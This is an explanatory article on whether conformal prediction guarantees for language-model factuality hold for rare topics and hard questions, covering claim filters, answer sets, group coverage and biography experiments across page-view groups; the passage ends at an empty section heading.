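# Do conformal guarantees for language models hold on rare topics and hard questions?

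## What does a conformal guarantee promise about a language model's answers?

Conformal prediction is a statistical procedure for keeping a predictive model's error rate within a chosen limit. The user picks the limit, say 10%, and the procedure uses labelled past examples to calculate how cautious the model's outputs must be to stay within it. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out the mathematics in a 2005 book. Much of the early work dealt with numbers and categories, such as a forecast with a margin of error or a short list of possible labels for an image. Around 2023, researchers began applying the method to the open-ended text of language models, the systems behind chatbots.

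Conformal guarantees are attractive because they assume so little. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the error rate holds for any number of examples and any model, even a poor one. This is useful for language models, which state falsehoods as fluently as facts and are too opaque for anyone to derive their error rates directly.

When a chatbot's answer is labeled "correct with 90% probability", the 90% describes a long run of prompts, though a reader will naturally apply it to that one answer. The run can mix biographies of heads of state with biographies of minor nineteenth-century politicians. The mathematics doesn't settle whether the 90% still holds on the rarer and harder prompts, so researchers have to test it.

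### How the procedure sets its threshold

The common version is split conformal prediction, so named because the examples that set the error rate stay separate from any that went into building the model. It needs a score, meaning a number that says how confident the system is in a claim or a candidate answer, and it produces a threshold, the cut-off on that score. For a method that deletes doubtful claims from an answer, the steps are these:

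1. Collect n prompts, run the model on them, and label which claims in its answers are true. These labelled prompts are the calibration set.
2. For each prompt, find the lowest threshold that would have made its output correct. A prompt on which the model made no mistakes needs hardly any threshold at all. A prompt on which it was confidently wrong needs a high one.
3. Sort these n numbers from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean "round up".
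4. Apply that one threshold to every new prompt.

With a calibration set of 99 prompts and α = 0.10, (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 numbers. A new prompt also has a lowest threshold that would make its output correct, but this value is unknown because nobody has labelled the answer. If the new prompt comes from the same source as the other 99, its value is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the hundred. The output is correct if the value ranks from 1st to 90th, which has a 90 in 100 chance of happening. The "+ 1" in the formula counts the new prompt in the ranking.

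*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) proves a lower and an upper bound on the chance that a language model's output is correct. The chance is at least 1 − α. It is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration prompts, provided that deleting claims can never make a correct output false and no two prompts tie. With 99 calibration prompts and α = 0.1, the average is between 90% and 91%, so if outputs for easy prompts are correct 99% of the time, outputs for other prompts have to be correct less than 90% of the time.

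A 90% target requires at least nine labelled prompts for calibration. With eight prompts and α = 0.10, the formula gives the ninth smallest of eight numbers, which doesn't exist, so the only safe option is to delete everything.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which Angelopoulos and colleagues describe informally as a sequence being equally likely to appear in any order. If someone shuffled the new prompt in among the calibration prompts, nothing about how the prompts arose would help anyone pick it out. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are random draws from a fixed pool. A developer who calibrates on trivia questions and then opens the system to questions about drug doses violates the assumption.

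Prompts can be exchangeable without resembling each other. A pool can contain prompts about famous and obscure people in any proportion, as long as the new prompts come from the same mix. A low success rate on obscure people therefore does not by itself show that the exchangeability assumption was violated.

### Claim filters and answer sets

Mohri and Hashimoto's method filters the claims in a model's answer. In their implementation, GPT-4 writes an answer, and another GPT-4 prompt splits it into separate claims. Each claim gets a score. The filter deletes every claim that scores below the threshold, and GPT-4 merges the remaining claims back into running text.

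Suppose a biography contains five claims with scores of 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1, and the claims scoring 4 and 1 are false. Removing both false claims requires a threshold above 4, which also removes the true claim that scored 2. If calibration sets the threshold at 3, the false claim scoring 4 stays in and the output counts as a failure, even though two of the three remaining claims are true.

In one real example, GPT-4 wrote a short biography of Michael Valpy, a Canadian journalist. With an 80% target, the filter removed his date and place of birth and a claim that he had been nominated three times for the Governor General's Award. It kept the claims about his newspaper career, his books on Canadian politics and his teaching.

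A filter's target can also be looser than "no false claims". In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) allowed up to three false claims per biography, because their scores predicted truth too weakly for a stricter rule to keep much of the text. "90% correct" is a weaker statement under that rule than under a zero-error rule, so a reader comparing experiments has to check which one applies. More recently, *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) tries to avoid deletion by calibrating a family of output distributions, so that the adjustment happens while the text is being generated.

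An answer set gives the user several candidate answers and aims to include at least one good one. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) draw answers from a model one at a time and discard any that look poor or nearly duplicate an earlier one. They stop when a confidence score for the whole set passes a threshold, or after 20 draws. What counts as good depends on the task. For trivia questions, an answer must match a reference exactly, apart from articles, capitals and punctuation. For chest X-ray reports, a separate program extracts 14 labels from the generated text, and these must match the labels from a radiologist's report.

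Quach and colleagues calibrate a little differently from the ranking recipe. They have three cut-offs to set (duplication, quality and stopping), so they test combinations statistically and keep one that passes. If no combination passes, the procedure returns no setting. With 95% probability over the choice of calibration data, the set contains an acceptable answer at least as often as the target requires. In 100 repeated trials, the average failure rate never exceeded the permitted one. The 95% guarantee protects against an unlucky calibration set, but the coverage is still an average over all prompts.

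### Empty outputs count in opposite ways

A claim filter that deletes everything counts as a success, because an empty text contains no false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto's proof relies on some threshold being high enough to leave an output that asserts nothing, and Cherian and colleagues likewise give an empty answer a loss of zero. For methods that return a set of answers, however, an empty set is a failure because it contains no acceptable answer.

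A filter can reach any target on any prompt by deleting every claim, so its coverage means little without its claim retention, the share of claims it keeps. Cherian and colleagues give an example in which GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, answers how often a person needs a shingles vaccine. A filter at the 90% level deletes nearly the whole answer, while one at the 63% level keeps nearly all of it.

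An answer set can succeed only if the model produces a right answer at some point, so returning nothing does not help. Quach and colleagues give a simplified calculation in which each draw is independently right with probability p, and reaching an error rate of α takes ⌈log α / log(1 − p)⌉ draws. For α = 0.10, that is four draws if the model is right half the time and 22 if p = 0.1, which exceeds their cap of 20. If the model never gets the question right, no number of draws is enough. Real draws are not independent, so these figures are only rough guides. In a filter, low coverage on hard questions means that false claims scored high enough to stay in, and a higher threshold would remove them along with some true ones. In an answer set, it may mean that the model never produced a right answer, in which case changing the threshold would not help.

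### Where the scores come from

Confidence scores often come from agreement among repeated samples. Mohri and Hashimoto have GPT-4 write five alternative answers to the same prompt and count how many contain a given claim, on the theory that claims the model makes up vary more from answer to answer. They also try asking GPT-4 directly how confident it is, and use that rating to break ties in the count. Quach and colleagues mostly use the probability the model assigns to its own text, but they also try a separate classifier to judge single sentences within a longer answer.

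The guarantee holds whichever of these scores a developer picks, even random numbers, which Mohri and Hashimoto include as a baseline. With a useless score, the filter deletes true claims along with false ones, so it retains far fewer claims, but average coverage still meets the target. Meeting the target on average is therefore no evidence that the score separates true claims from false ones on any kind of prompt.

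### Marginal coverage and group coverage

Coverage is the share of prompts on which the output meets its target: no more false claims than allowed for a filter, at least one acceptable answer for a set. Write X for a new prompt. The ordinary method guarantees marginal coverage, which averages over the whole prompt mix:

P(the output for X meets its target) ≥ 1 − α

Group coverage is the same probability among prompts of one kind, G, such as biographies of people whose Wikipedia pages few people view:

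P(the output for X meets its target | X belongs to G)

The ordinary conformal method guarantees nothing about coverage within a particular group. Angelopoulos and colleagues write marginal coverage as a weighted average of the group coverages, so some groups can fall below the target even when the average meets it. If the target is 90% and a group's coverage is 82%, the group has a shortfall of 8 percentage points.

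The guarantee also averages over the draw of the calibration set. A developer calibrates once, and the threshold from that sample may be somewhat high or low. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the distribution of the resulting coverage for independent draws. In the example with 99 prompts, its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points. Long-run coverage of 87% in a system calibrated this way would therefore reflect mildly bad luck and would not contradict the theorem. The same chance variation affects the coverage measured for every group, so a gap of two or three points from a single small calibration set is weak evidence of anything beyond chance.

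### The first test on biographies

Mohri and Hashimoto tested their filter on questions that people had typed into Google, mathematical word problems, and FActScore, a benchmark that checks generated biographies of real people fact by fact. They took the first 50 inputs from each dataset and labelled every claim themselves using Google searches, because they had found extensive errors in the crowd-sourced labels of earlier studies. They counted subjective claims as correct and unverifiable claims as false.

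They then split the 50 examples at random into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing, set the threshold on the calibration half, measured coverage on the test half, and repeated this 1,000 times. Average coverage followed the target closely. For biographies, only about a quarter of GPT-4's unfiltered answers were free of false claims. The filter could raise that to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On the Google questions, it added about 15 percentage points by removing roughly a quarter of the claims. On the mathematics, a similar gain required removing only about a tenth.

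As a check on the theorem this is convincing, and it is also about all that 50 biographies can support. Coverage varied from split to split with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Part of that is just the coarseness of the test half, in which a single biography is worth 4 points. (The paper by Cherian and colleagues puts the number of annotated biographies at 25, which is the size of one half.)

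These data were too few to examine groups separately. When Cherian and colleagues later collected 8,516 names from Wikipedia and sorted them into five groups by page views, the smallest group held 1.5% of the people. A sample of 50 would contain, on average, less than one person from that group. Mohri and Hashimoto list among the limits of their work that the guarantee is marginal and applies to one fixed distribution of prompts.

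## How can coverage hold on average and fail on rare or hard prompts?

The ordinary method applies the same threshold to every prompt. If hard prompts need a higher threshold than easy ones, a single threshold will be stricter than necessary for the easy ones and too lenient for the hard ones. Average coverage can still match the target exactly.

Suppose the prompts fall into K groups, where w₁ is the share of prompts in the first group, c₁ is its group coverage, and so on. The weighted average that Angelopoulos and colleagues use is then

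marginal coverage = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_K c_K ≥ 1 − α

A little extra coverage in a large group can offset a deep shortfall in a small one.

### A worked example

A prompt's required threshold is the lowest threshold that would make its output correct. In an invented example, scores run from 0 to 1. Common topics make up 80% of prompts, and their required thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. Rare topics make up the other 20%, and their required thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

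For any threshold t up to 0.5, coverage is 2t on common topics and t on rare ones, so the average is 0.8 × 2t + 0.2 × t = 1.8t. A 90% target gives t = 0.5. At that threshold every output on a common topic is correct, and so is half of the output on rare topics: 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%. The guarantee holds exactly, and a reader who asks about a rare topic gets a false claim every second time. (If rare topics later grew to half of all prompts, the average would drop to 75%.)

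If each kind of topic had its own threshold, common topics would need only 0.45 and rare topics 0.90. If claim scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 on both kinds of topic, the single threshold keeps half of all claims, while separate thresholds keep 55% on common topics and 10% on rare ones, or 46% overall. When Cherian and colleagues let the threshold depend on the topic, the filter also kept more claims about frequently viewed subjects and fewer about rare ones.

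The size of the shortfall also depends on the target. The same two kinds of topic give these results under a single threshold:

| Target level | Single threshold | Coverage, common topics | Coverage, rare topics | Shortfall, rare topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.44 | 89% | 44% | 36 points |
| 90% | 0.50 | 100% | 50% | 40 points |
| 95% | 0.75 | 100% | 75% | 20 points |
| 99% | 0.95 | 100% | 95% | 4 points |

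Once coverage on common topics reaches 100%, further tightening can raise it only on rare topics, so the gap closes. The drawback is that every prompt then has a threshold of 0.95. Two experiments with different coverage targets can therefore show very different shortfalls, even with the same prompts and scores.

More calibration data would not help, because the 90% threshold in this example would still be 0.5 even with a million labelled prompts. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* that, with unlimited data, a group's coverage falls below the target exactly when the threshold it would need on its own is higher than the pooled one. They worked on forecasts of Alzheimer's biomarkers, not on text. Among their larger patient groups, coverage fell as the ratio of the group's own threshold to the pooled one rose, with a correlation of −0.83 over 90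 cases.

But coverage won't necessarily fall below the target just because a topic is rare. Suppose the score counts how many repeated samples contain a claim, and the samples disagree more about obscure people. Both true and false claims about those people will then get lower scores, and the pooled threshold will delete more of them. Coverage on obscure people could match or even exceed the target, but their biographies would be very short. The experiments on little-known people test whether this happens.

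### How bad can it get for a small group?

The average does put a limit on the damage. Let w be the share of prompts in group G. Failures inside the group are a part of all failures, so

α ≥ P(output fails) ≥ P(output fails and X belongs to G) = w × P(output fails | X belongs to G)

Dividing by w shows that the group's error rate is at most α/w. Barber, Candès and colleagues use this step in a short proof in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019). Subtracting α from α/w gives a limit on the shortfall, α(1 − w)/w, which Zhong and colleagues also derive.

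In the worked example, α/w = 0.10/0.20 = 50%, which equals the error rate on rare topics. This is the worst case for a group of that size, because all the permitted failures fall on the rare topics.

At a 90% target, the error rate can be at most 20% in a group that makes up half of the prompts, but it can reach 100% in a group that makes up a tenth of them. **A method can fail on every prompt in a group without violating the guarantee if the group's share of prompts is no larger than the permitted error rate.** Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but possibly for none of the patients under 25. This can happen if the under-25s make up no more than 5% of the patients. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives a milder example of a method that errs for 10% of men and 0% of women. He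 remarks that both could object to calling the error rate 5%.

Average coverage is also a poor way to detect these failures. If coverage fell from 90% to 50% in a group as small as Cherian and colleagues' least-viewed 1.5% of people, the average would fall by 0.015 × 40 = 0.6 percentage points. If the group's coverage fell to zero, the average would fall by 1.35 points. A calibration set of 99 prompts produces larger swings than that by chance, so a developer who monitors only the average would probably miss the drop.

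A crude remedy is to make the overall target much stricter. To keep the error rate at or below α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the prompts, it is enough to run the ordinary method at an error rate of αδ. Barber and colleagues calculate that protecting every group of at least 10% at the 95% level takes an overall target of 99.5%. In the worked example, protecting the rare topics at 90% takes a target of 98%, which sets the threshold at 0.90 for every topic. The filter then keeps only 10% of claims across all topics, compared with 46% under separate thresholds. Protecting a group of 1.5% at the same 90% level would take a target of 99.85%. With fewer than 666 labelled prompts, the ranking formula would then give a threshold that deletes every claim.

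### Three causes that look alike in the coverage figures

One possible reason rare topics would need a higher threshold is that answers about them contain more false claims. Suppose each false claim has a 5% chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. An answer with two false claims has all of them removed with probability 0.95² ≈ 90%, and an answer with ten does with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%. The score is equally good at detecting each false claim in both answers, so the second fails more often only because it has more of them. The number of false claims also matters when the rule tolerates up to three, as in Cherian and colleagues' biographies, because only answers that start with at least four can fail.

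A second possibility is that the score separates true claims from false ones less well on rare topics. If an answer has only two false claims, but each independently has a 30% chance of surviving the filter, the filtered answer will be free of false claims 49% of the time.

Scores based on agreement between samples fail in this way when the model keeps repeating the same false claim. If each new sample has a 20% chance of repeating a false birthplace, all five samples repeat it about 0.03% of the time. If that chance is 90%, all five repeat it 59% of the time. When all five agree, the false claim gets the highest possible score, so any threshold that removes it also removes every other claim.

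Cherian and colleagues found that their scores tracked the truth less closely on biographies than on medical answers, so score quality varies with the kind of prompt. However, this comparison between two tasks doesn't establish that score quality differs between famous and obscure people.

Coverage figures alone can't distinguish these two causes, since either could produce 60% and 49%. The first check is to count the false claims per answer in each group before any filtering. The second is to repeatedly draw one true and one false claim at random from the same group and record how often the true one scores higher. A result of 50% means the score does no better than chance in that group. This measure doesn't depend on the number of false claims, so it isolates the quality of the score.

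If the answers merely contain more errors, a developer only needs to raise the threshold, but if the score has stopped working, only a better score would help. Both problems could easily occur together.

Answer sets can also fail because the model may never produce a correct answer. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) defines a prompt's required threshold by the best-scoring correct answer among the sampled candidates, so a prompt with no correct candidate has no such threshold. If 15% of a group's prompts have no correct candidate, the group's coverage cannot exceed 85%.

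A developer can find the highest coverage any threshold could reach for a group of prompts by returning all the candidates and measuring coverage on that group. If the group's actual coverage is lower, a looser threshold can recover the difference. Raising coverage beyond that maximum takes more samples or a better model.

Ye and colleagues ran a simulation in which they drew 50 candidates per prompt, made correct candidates scarcer as difficulty rose, and calibrated on 10,000 prompts with a 90% coverage target. A single threshold achieved 90.2% coverage overall but 57.4% in the worst difficulty group. A threshold that varied with difficulty raised coverage in the worst group to 88.7%, and the average set shrank slightly, from 16.7 candidates to 15.5. Correct candidates were therefore available for most of the prompts where the single threshold had failed.

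Their results differ on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. At a 95% target, one version of their method kept an average of 4.59 out of five sampled answers, but coverage in the worst group was only 88.8%. Since the method discarded so few answers, a likely explanation is that none of the five was correct for some questions. The average doesn't prove this, because the discarded answers may have been concentrated in the worst group.

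### Why no method can promise 90% on every prompt

What a user would really like is a guarantee for the prompt in hand:

P(the output for X meets its target | X = x) ≥ 1 − α, for every prompt x

Vovk proved that no method can guarantee coverage on each individual input for every possible source of data and still produce useful prediction sets, except on inputs that recur exactly. When the possible answers form a fixed list, each answer, right or wrong, must appear in the set with probability at least 1 − α, the target coverage. For a multiple-choice question with four options and a 90% target, the set must contain at least 3.6 options on average. When the answer is a number, the interval must be infinitely long at least 90% of the time at the same target.

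The proof in Angelopoulos and colleagues' textbook compares our world with an imagined one. It starts with a question that nobody has asked before, such as the birthplace of a minor politician, and any answer, however absurd. In the imagined world, each prompt has a tiny probability ε of being this question, and the absurd answer is the true one. The two worlds are otherwise identical. A calibration set of n prompts contains the question with probability at most nε, and ε can be as small as we like, so the labelled data and the outputs a method computes from them almost certainly look the same in both worlds. But the guarantee must also hold in the imagined world, so the set for this question must include the absurd answer at least 90% of the time. The same argument applies to every other answer.

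Such a method is uninformative in every world, not only in strange ones like the second one, because it must work without information about which world it is in. It does no better than a trivial procedure that returns every possible answer on a random 90% of prompts and nothing on the rest. The equivalent claim filter, which nobody would want, satisfies the guarantee for each prompt by deleting the whole text on a random 90% of prompts and leaving the other 10% as the model wrote them.

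The theorem covers only inputs that have zero probability of recurring, but people do type the same popular questions word for word. Vovk points out that a method can calibrate on a recurring input alone, ignoring all other examples, if it has enough examples of that input. A question about a minor politician, however, will probably not appear in the calibration set. If it doesn't, the version of the method that Angelopoulos and colleagues describe for recurring inputs has to return every possible answer.

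If similar prompts need similar thresholds, the threshold for a rare prompt can be estimated from labelled prompts that resemble it. Barber and colleagues cite research that uses assumptions to achieve coverage for each input in the limit of ever more data. The guarantee then depends on the similarity assumption, which is hard to check on a topic with few labelled examples.

Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement than coverage for every single input, which is coverage in every group above some share δ of inputs, without naming the groups in advance. They proved that any method that achieves this is essentially no better than simply lowering the overall error rate to αδ.

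The reason is roughly that "every group" includes groups that can be identified only with hindsight. One such group contains all the prompts on which the output fails, plus enough successes to make up a share δ of all prompts. Its error rate is the overall error rate divided by δ, so keeping it at or below α requires an overall error rate of at most αδ, as in the crude remedy.

### What remains possible for named groups

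Useful guarantees are possible again if the list of groups is fixed in advance, not chosen in hindsight. A particular question may never recur, but "biographies of people with fewer than 100 page views" will appear repeatedly in a large enough calibration set. The ranking argument works as before within each group, so a developer can calibrate each group separately and get at least 90% coverage in each. Vovk proves this for any fixed division of the examples into categories. In the worked example, calibrating the groups separately gives the thresholds of 0.45 and 0.90.

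Calibrating each group separately requires more labelled data. Each group needs at least nine calibration prompts of its own for a 90% target, or 19 for a 95% target, and many more for a stable threshold. If a group makes up 1.5% of prompts, the developer has to label about 600 prompts to get nine from that group, unless they seek them out.

Setting a separate threshold for each group can lower coverage when the groups are too small. In Zhong and colleagues' Alzheimer's data, patients with two copies of a high-risk gene variant had 87% coverage under the pooled threshold but only 56% under a threshold set from their group alone, at a 90% target. These figures come from 45 test visits, but the cause is clear. The groups were so small that the formula often gave an infinitely wide forecast, so Zhong and colleagues used the largest calibration error as the threshold instead. With that substitute,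 a group with four calibration patients gets 4/5 = 80% coverage whatever the target.

Real groups also overlap. A prompt about a little-known person can be written in a little-used language, so it isn't obvious which threshold applies. Barber and colleagues use the strictest threshold among all the groups a prompt belongs to, which is safe but can delete far more than necessary.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, found a less wasteful solution. They start from a condition that contains the different kinds of coverage as special cases:

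E[ f(X) × (1{the output for X meets its target} − (1 − α)) ] = 0

Here 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, E is the average over prompts and calibration sets, and f is a weighting of prompts. If f is 1 everywhere, the condition means that marginal coverage equals 1 − α. If f is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, the condition means that coverage within that group equals 1 − α. If the condition has to hold for every f, it becomes a guarantee for each single prompt, which is impossible. Gibbs and colleagues require the condition only for a list of weightings that the developer chooses, such as one for each named group.

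The method sets a prompt's threshold by adding up adjustable numbers, one for each group the prompt belongs to. It fits these numbers to the calibration set. For a 90% target, the fit penalizes a threshold that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. The best fit then leaves about 10% of the required thresholds in each group above the fitted thresholds. Including the new prompt in the fit, with trial values standing in for its unknown required threshold, turns this approximate result into a guarantee.

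For G groups and n calibration prompts, coverage in a group that makes up a share w of the prompts is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + G/((n + 1)w). With five groups and 5,000 calibration prompts, a group with 40% of the prompts can exceed its target by at most 0.25 percentage points, and a group with 1.5% can exceed it by at most 6.7 points. Excess coverage in a claim filter usually means that the filter deletes claims needlessly, so small groups may still lose more text than they should. Gibbs and colleagues also give a randomised version whose coverage equals the target exactly. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends guarantees for overlapping groups to groups that depend on the correct answer as well as the prompt.

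All of this requires the developer to know which groups matter. For a claim filter, the system must also recognise a prompt's group before anyone has checked the answer. Page views are easy to look up, but difficulty has to be estimated. Ye and colleagues do this, for instance, from the average score that a separate model gives to the sampled answers. The guarantee then applies to prompts that are estimated to be hard, which are not exactly the prompts that are hard.

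Coverage within a named group is also an average, so the α/w limit applies again inside the group. With 90% coverage on rare topics as a whole, the output could be wrong every time on some tenth of them.

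## Does coverage fall in biographies of little-known people?

Biographies are a convenient place to look for a gap in coverage, because Wikipedia's page views give a ready measure of each person's fame.

Theory alone doesn't show whether coverage falls. A language model probably makes more mistakes about little-known people, which would lower coverage, but its claims about them may also score so low that the filter deletes nearly all of those claims.

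The people in these experiments come from Wikipedia or from Wikidata, its companion database of structured facts, because a program can check a claim only against a reference text. The experiments therefore exclude people who are truly unknown. "Little-known" here means a person whose Wikipedia page gets few views, or about whom Wikidata records few facts.

### The page-view experiment

Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo write a biography for each of their 8,516 names. A program checked every claim against passages from Wikipedia, so the program's mistakes affect the measured coverage. A biography met its target if at most three false claims remained after filtering. The researchers split the data at random 200 times, each time using 5,890 biographies for calibration and 2,500 for testing. They also sorted the people into five groups by page views in January 2023.

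| Group by page views | Share of people | Calibration biographies per split | Test biographies per split | Highest error rate a 90% average allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most viewed | 8.7% | 512 | 218 | 100% |
| Second | 30.9% | 1,820 | 773 | 32% |
| Third | 39.5% | 2,327 | 988 | 25% |
| Fourth | 19.3% | 1,137 | 483 | 52% |
| Least viewed | 1.5% | 88 | 38 | 100% |

The last three columns are calculated from the shares, and the last one gives the α/w limit. Average coverage of 90% does not guarantee any coverage for the two smallest groups, though there are good reasons to expect a model to do well on the most-viewed people.

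When the filter used one threshold for everyone, it exceeded the three-error limit more often for rarely viewed people than for widely viewed ones. Cherian and colleagues describe correctness as "substantially lower" for under-represented subjects. They plot each group's failure rate but give no values in the text, so their paper is better evidence for the direction of the gap than for its size. The figure for the smallest group is the least reliable, because the group has only about 128 people and the 200 random splits reuse them.

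Whatever its size, the drop in coverage answers part of the question that theory left open. False claims about rarely viewed people must have passed a threshold that was adequate for everyone else often enough to lower coverage. Low scores may have removed every claim from some of these biographies, but not from enough of them to offset the errors that got through.

Cherian and colleagues then let the threshold vary with page views, using the fitting method of Gibbs and colleagues. Coverage evened out across the five groups. The filter now kept fewer claims about rarely viewed people, so readers who ask about them get shorter biographies in exchange for the promised reliability. This is a desirable trade, though filtering does not improve the claims the model generates.

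Allowing three false claims affects how far these results apply to a stricter filter. Suppose a biography contains five false claims, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. If three of them may stay, the threshold only has to be just above 0.4. If none may stay, the threshold depends on the false claim in which the system has most confidence, so it has to be just above 0.9. Few true claims will score that high.

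### The size of the gap when no false claims are allowed

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the same collection of biographies under the strict rule, with people grouped by low, medium and high page views and results averaged over 30 trials. The table compares the ordinary single-threshold filter with the paper's own run of Cherian's method, which adapts the threshold to the prompt.

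| Target level | Single threshold, low views | Single threshold, high views | Adaptive threshold, low views | Adaptive threshold, high views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 85% | 79% | 81% |
| 90% | 87% | 91% | 88% | 92% |
| 95% | 94% | 95% | 92% | 95% |

With a single threshold, coverage in the low-view group fell short by 6 percentage points at the 80% target, 3 points at 90% and 1 point at 95%. Average coverage was 81%, 90% and 95%, so a developer who looked only at the averages would have missed the shortfall.

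For low-view people, the filter's error rate is 1.2 to 1.3 times the allowed rate at all three targets. It fails on 26% of them at the 80% target (against an allowed 20%), 13% at the 90% target (against 10%) and 6% at the 95% target (against 5%). The gap shrinks in percentage points, but stricter targets also leave fewer failures overall. Rounding matters for the ratio at 95%, but there is little sign that a stricter target makes the guarantee proportionally more accurate for this group.

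At the 80% target, coverage was 74% for people with low page views, 84% for medium and 85% for high. The plain average of these is 81%, the same as the overall figure, so the low-view group probably contains about a third of the people. That would make it much broader than the bottom group in Cherian and colleagues' study, and it would mix moderately obscure people with very obscure ones. Coverage for the most obscure could be well below 74% without showing up in these figures.

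For a group of that size, the α/w limit allows a shortfall of up to 40 points at the 80% target, far more than the 6 points measured. Most of the failures are still in biographies of people with medium or high page views, because there are more of them.

The single-threshold filter achieved this coverage by deleting nearly all of the text. At the 80% target, it kept 3% of the claims about low-view people and 2% of those about high-view people. If a biography has about 25 claims, 3% is about 75 claims per 100 biographies. Of those 100 biographies, 26 contained at least one false claim, so at least a third of the remaining claims were false. The same calculation gives at least 30% for high-view people, so under this assumption about length, even the highest-scoring claims were unreliable for both groups.

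Low scores do not seem to have made the filter more cautious about obscure people in this experiment. If claims about them generally scored lower, the common threshold would have removed a larger share of their claims. The retention figures show that it removed about the same share or slightly less, though with numbers as small as 2% and 3%, rounding could account for the difference.

The size of the gap also depends on how the people are grouped. Noh and colleagues also grouped the biographies by how likely they were to contain false claims, which a program estimated from the prompt and the claims. At the 80% target, coverage was 81% in all three risk groups. A developer who checked only these groups would have missed the 11-point difference between the low and high page-view groups.

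### Two attempts to correct the page-view gap

The adaptive threshold worked less well for Noh and colleagues than in the original experiment. At the 80% target, it nearly closed the gap, bringing coverage for low-view and high-view people within 2 points. At 90%, the two groups were still 4 points apart, the same as with the single threshold. At 95%, the adaptive method covered only 92% of low-view people, worse than the ordinary filter.

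This doesn't contradict the theory, which guarantees coverage only for the groups that the developer lists. Noh and colleagues blame the method's linear functions, which they say cannot capture complicated groupings. That criticism is fair for groups that depend on the meaning of the text, but page views are a number, and a linear function can have a separate term for each range of page views. The two experiments also allow different numbers of false claims, and in this one a rival team ran the method as a baseline. The disagreement is therefore about one implementation on one dataset, and the original finding that coverage can be evened out remains plausible.

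Even so, the adaptive method kept 18% of the claims about low-view people at the 80% target, compared with 3% for the single threshold.

Noh and colleagues propose their own method, MACI, which calibrates each page-view group separately. Three newer language models (Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3) estimate the probability that each claim is true. MACI takes a weighted average of their estimates, sorts the claims from most to least probable, and computes a running product of the probabilities. With claims at 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, the running product is 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.50, so a threshold of 0.80 keeps the first three claims. If the claims are independent and the estimates are good, the product is the probability that all the claims kept so far are true.

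At a 90% target, MACI covered 91% of people with low page views and 90% of those with medium or high page views, and it kept between 27% and 31% of the claims in each group. The gap in claims kept was wider at an 80% target, with 36% for low page views, 46% for medium and 51% for high. At 95%, it kept 11% or 12% of the claims in each group.

Separate thresholds explain only part of this, because MACI also changes the score and the rule for combining scores. Calibrating each group separately secures its coverage, by the ranking argument, but the additional text must come largely from better scores and the product rule.

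A method can also keep more text by guaranteeing a lower level of coverage. One version of Cherian and colleagues' method does this by choosing a different error rate for each prompt. When Noh and colleagues set it to keep about as much text as MACI, coverage fell to 71% for low-view people, 73% for medium and 74% for high. The guaranteed level was lower too, so these numbers are not shortfalls in the usual sense. A biography labeled "70%" that is right 70% of the time meets its guarantee, but it is a poor substitute for one that is right 90% of the time.

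### Seventy-seven overlapping groups

Noh's experiment reuses the old biographies, so it doesn't cover other people or biographies written by other models. Liu and Wu (2024) come closer to an independent test in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*. They took 8,541 people named in the short answers or accompanying Wikipedia articles in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. Two small open models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct, wrote the biographies, averaging 24 and 35 claims respectively. Llama 2 also split the texts into claims and helped check them against Wikipedia, so the labels depend partly on a weak model.

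All the answering models in these experiments are old. Noh's team used newer models to score the claims, but none of these studies used a model from 2025 or 2026 to write the biographies. Newer models may well know more about people with few page views, but we don't yet know what scores their remaining errors would get.

Liu and Wu built their groups from five attributes in Wikidata:

- the number of recorded properties: under 25, 25 to 49, 50 to 99, or at least 100
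- nationality: Asia/Pacific, Europe/Middle East, North America, or Latin/South America/Africa
- sex or gender
- whether the entry lists a sport, which they use as a sign that the person plays professionally
- whether the entry links to IMDb, the film and television database

Single attributes and pairs of attributes gave 77 groups. A person can belong to many at once, such as "women", "North Americans" and "North American women". Of these attributes, only the number of properties measures obscurity. Liu and Wu describe it as a proxy for how much information about a person is available online. The proxy is rough, because a minor actor with entries in many databases could outrank a historically important person about whom Wikidata records little.

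They also left out any group with less than 5% of the test data, a sensible precaution against noise. Every remaining group therefore had at least about 85 test biographies, but a group as small as Cherian's least-viewed 1.5% could not appear. The people come from search questions and related articles, so the sample probably leans towards those the public has some interest in.

The main experiment used ten random splits, each with 80% of the people for calibration and 20% for testing. Liu and Wu tried targets from 50% to 90% and three kinds of score: agreement with four further samples, the probability that the model assigns to "true" when asked about a claim, and the model's own confidence rating. They allowed no false claims. Average coverage was always close to the target, but the mean absolute error across groups reached 0.1 in some cases.

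### What a mean absolute error of 0.1 means

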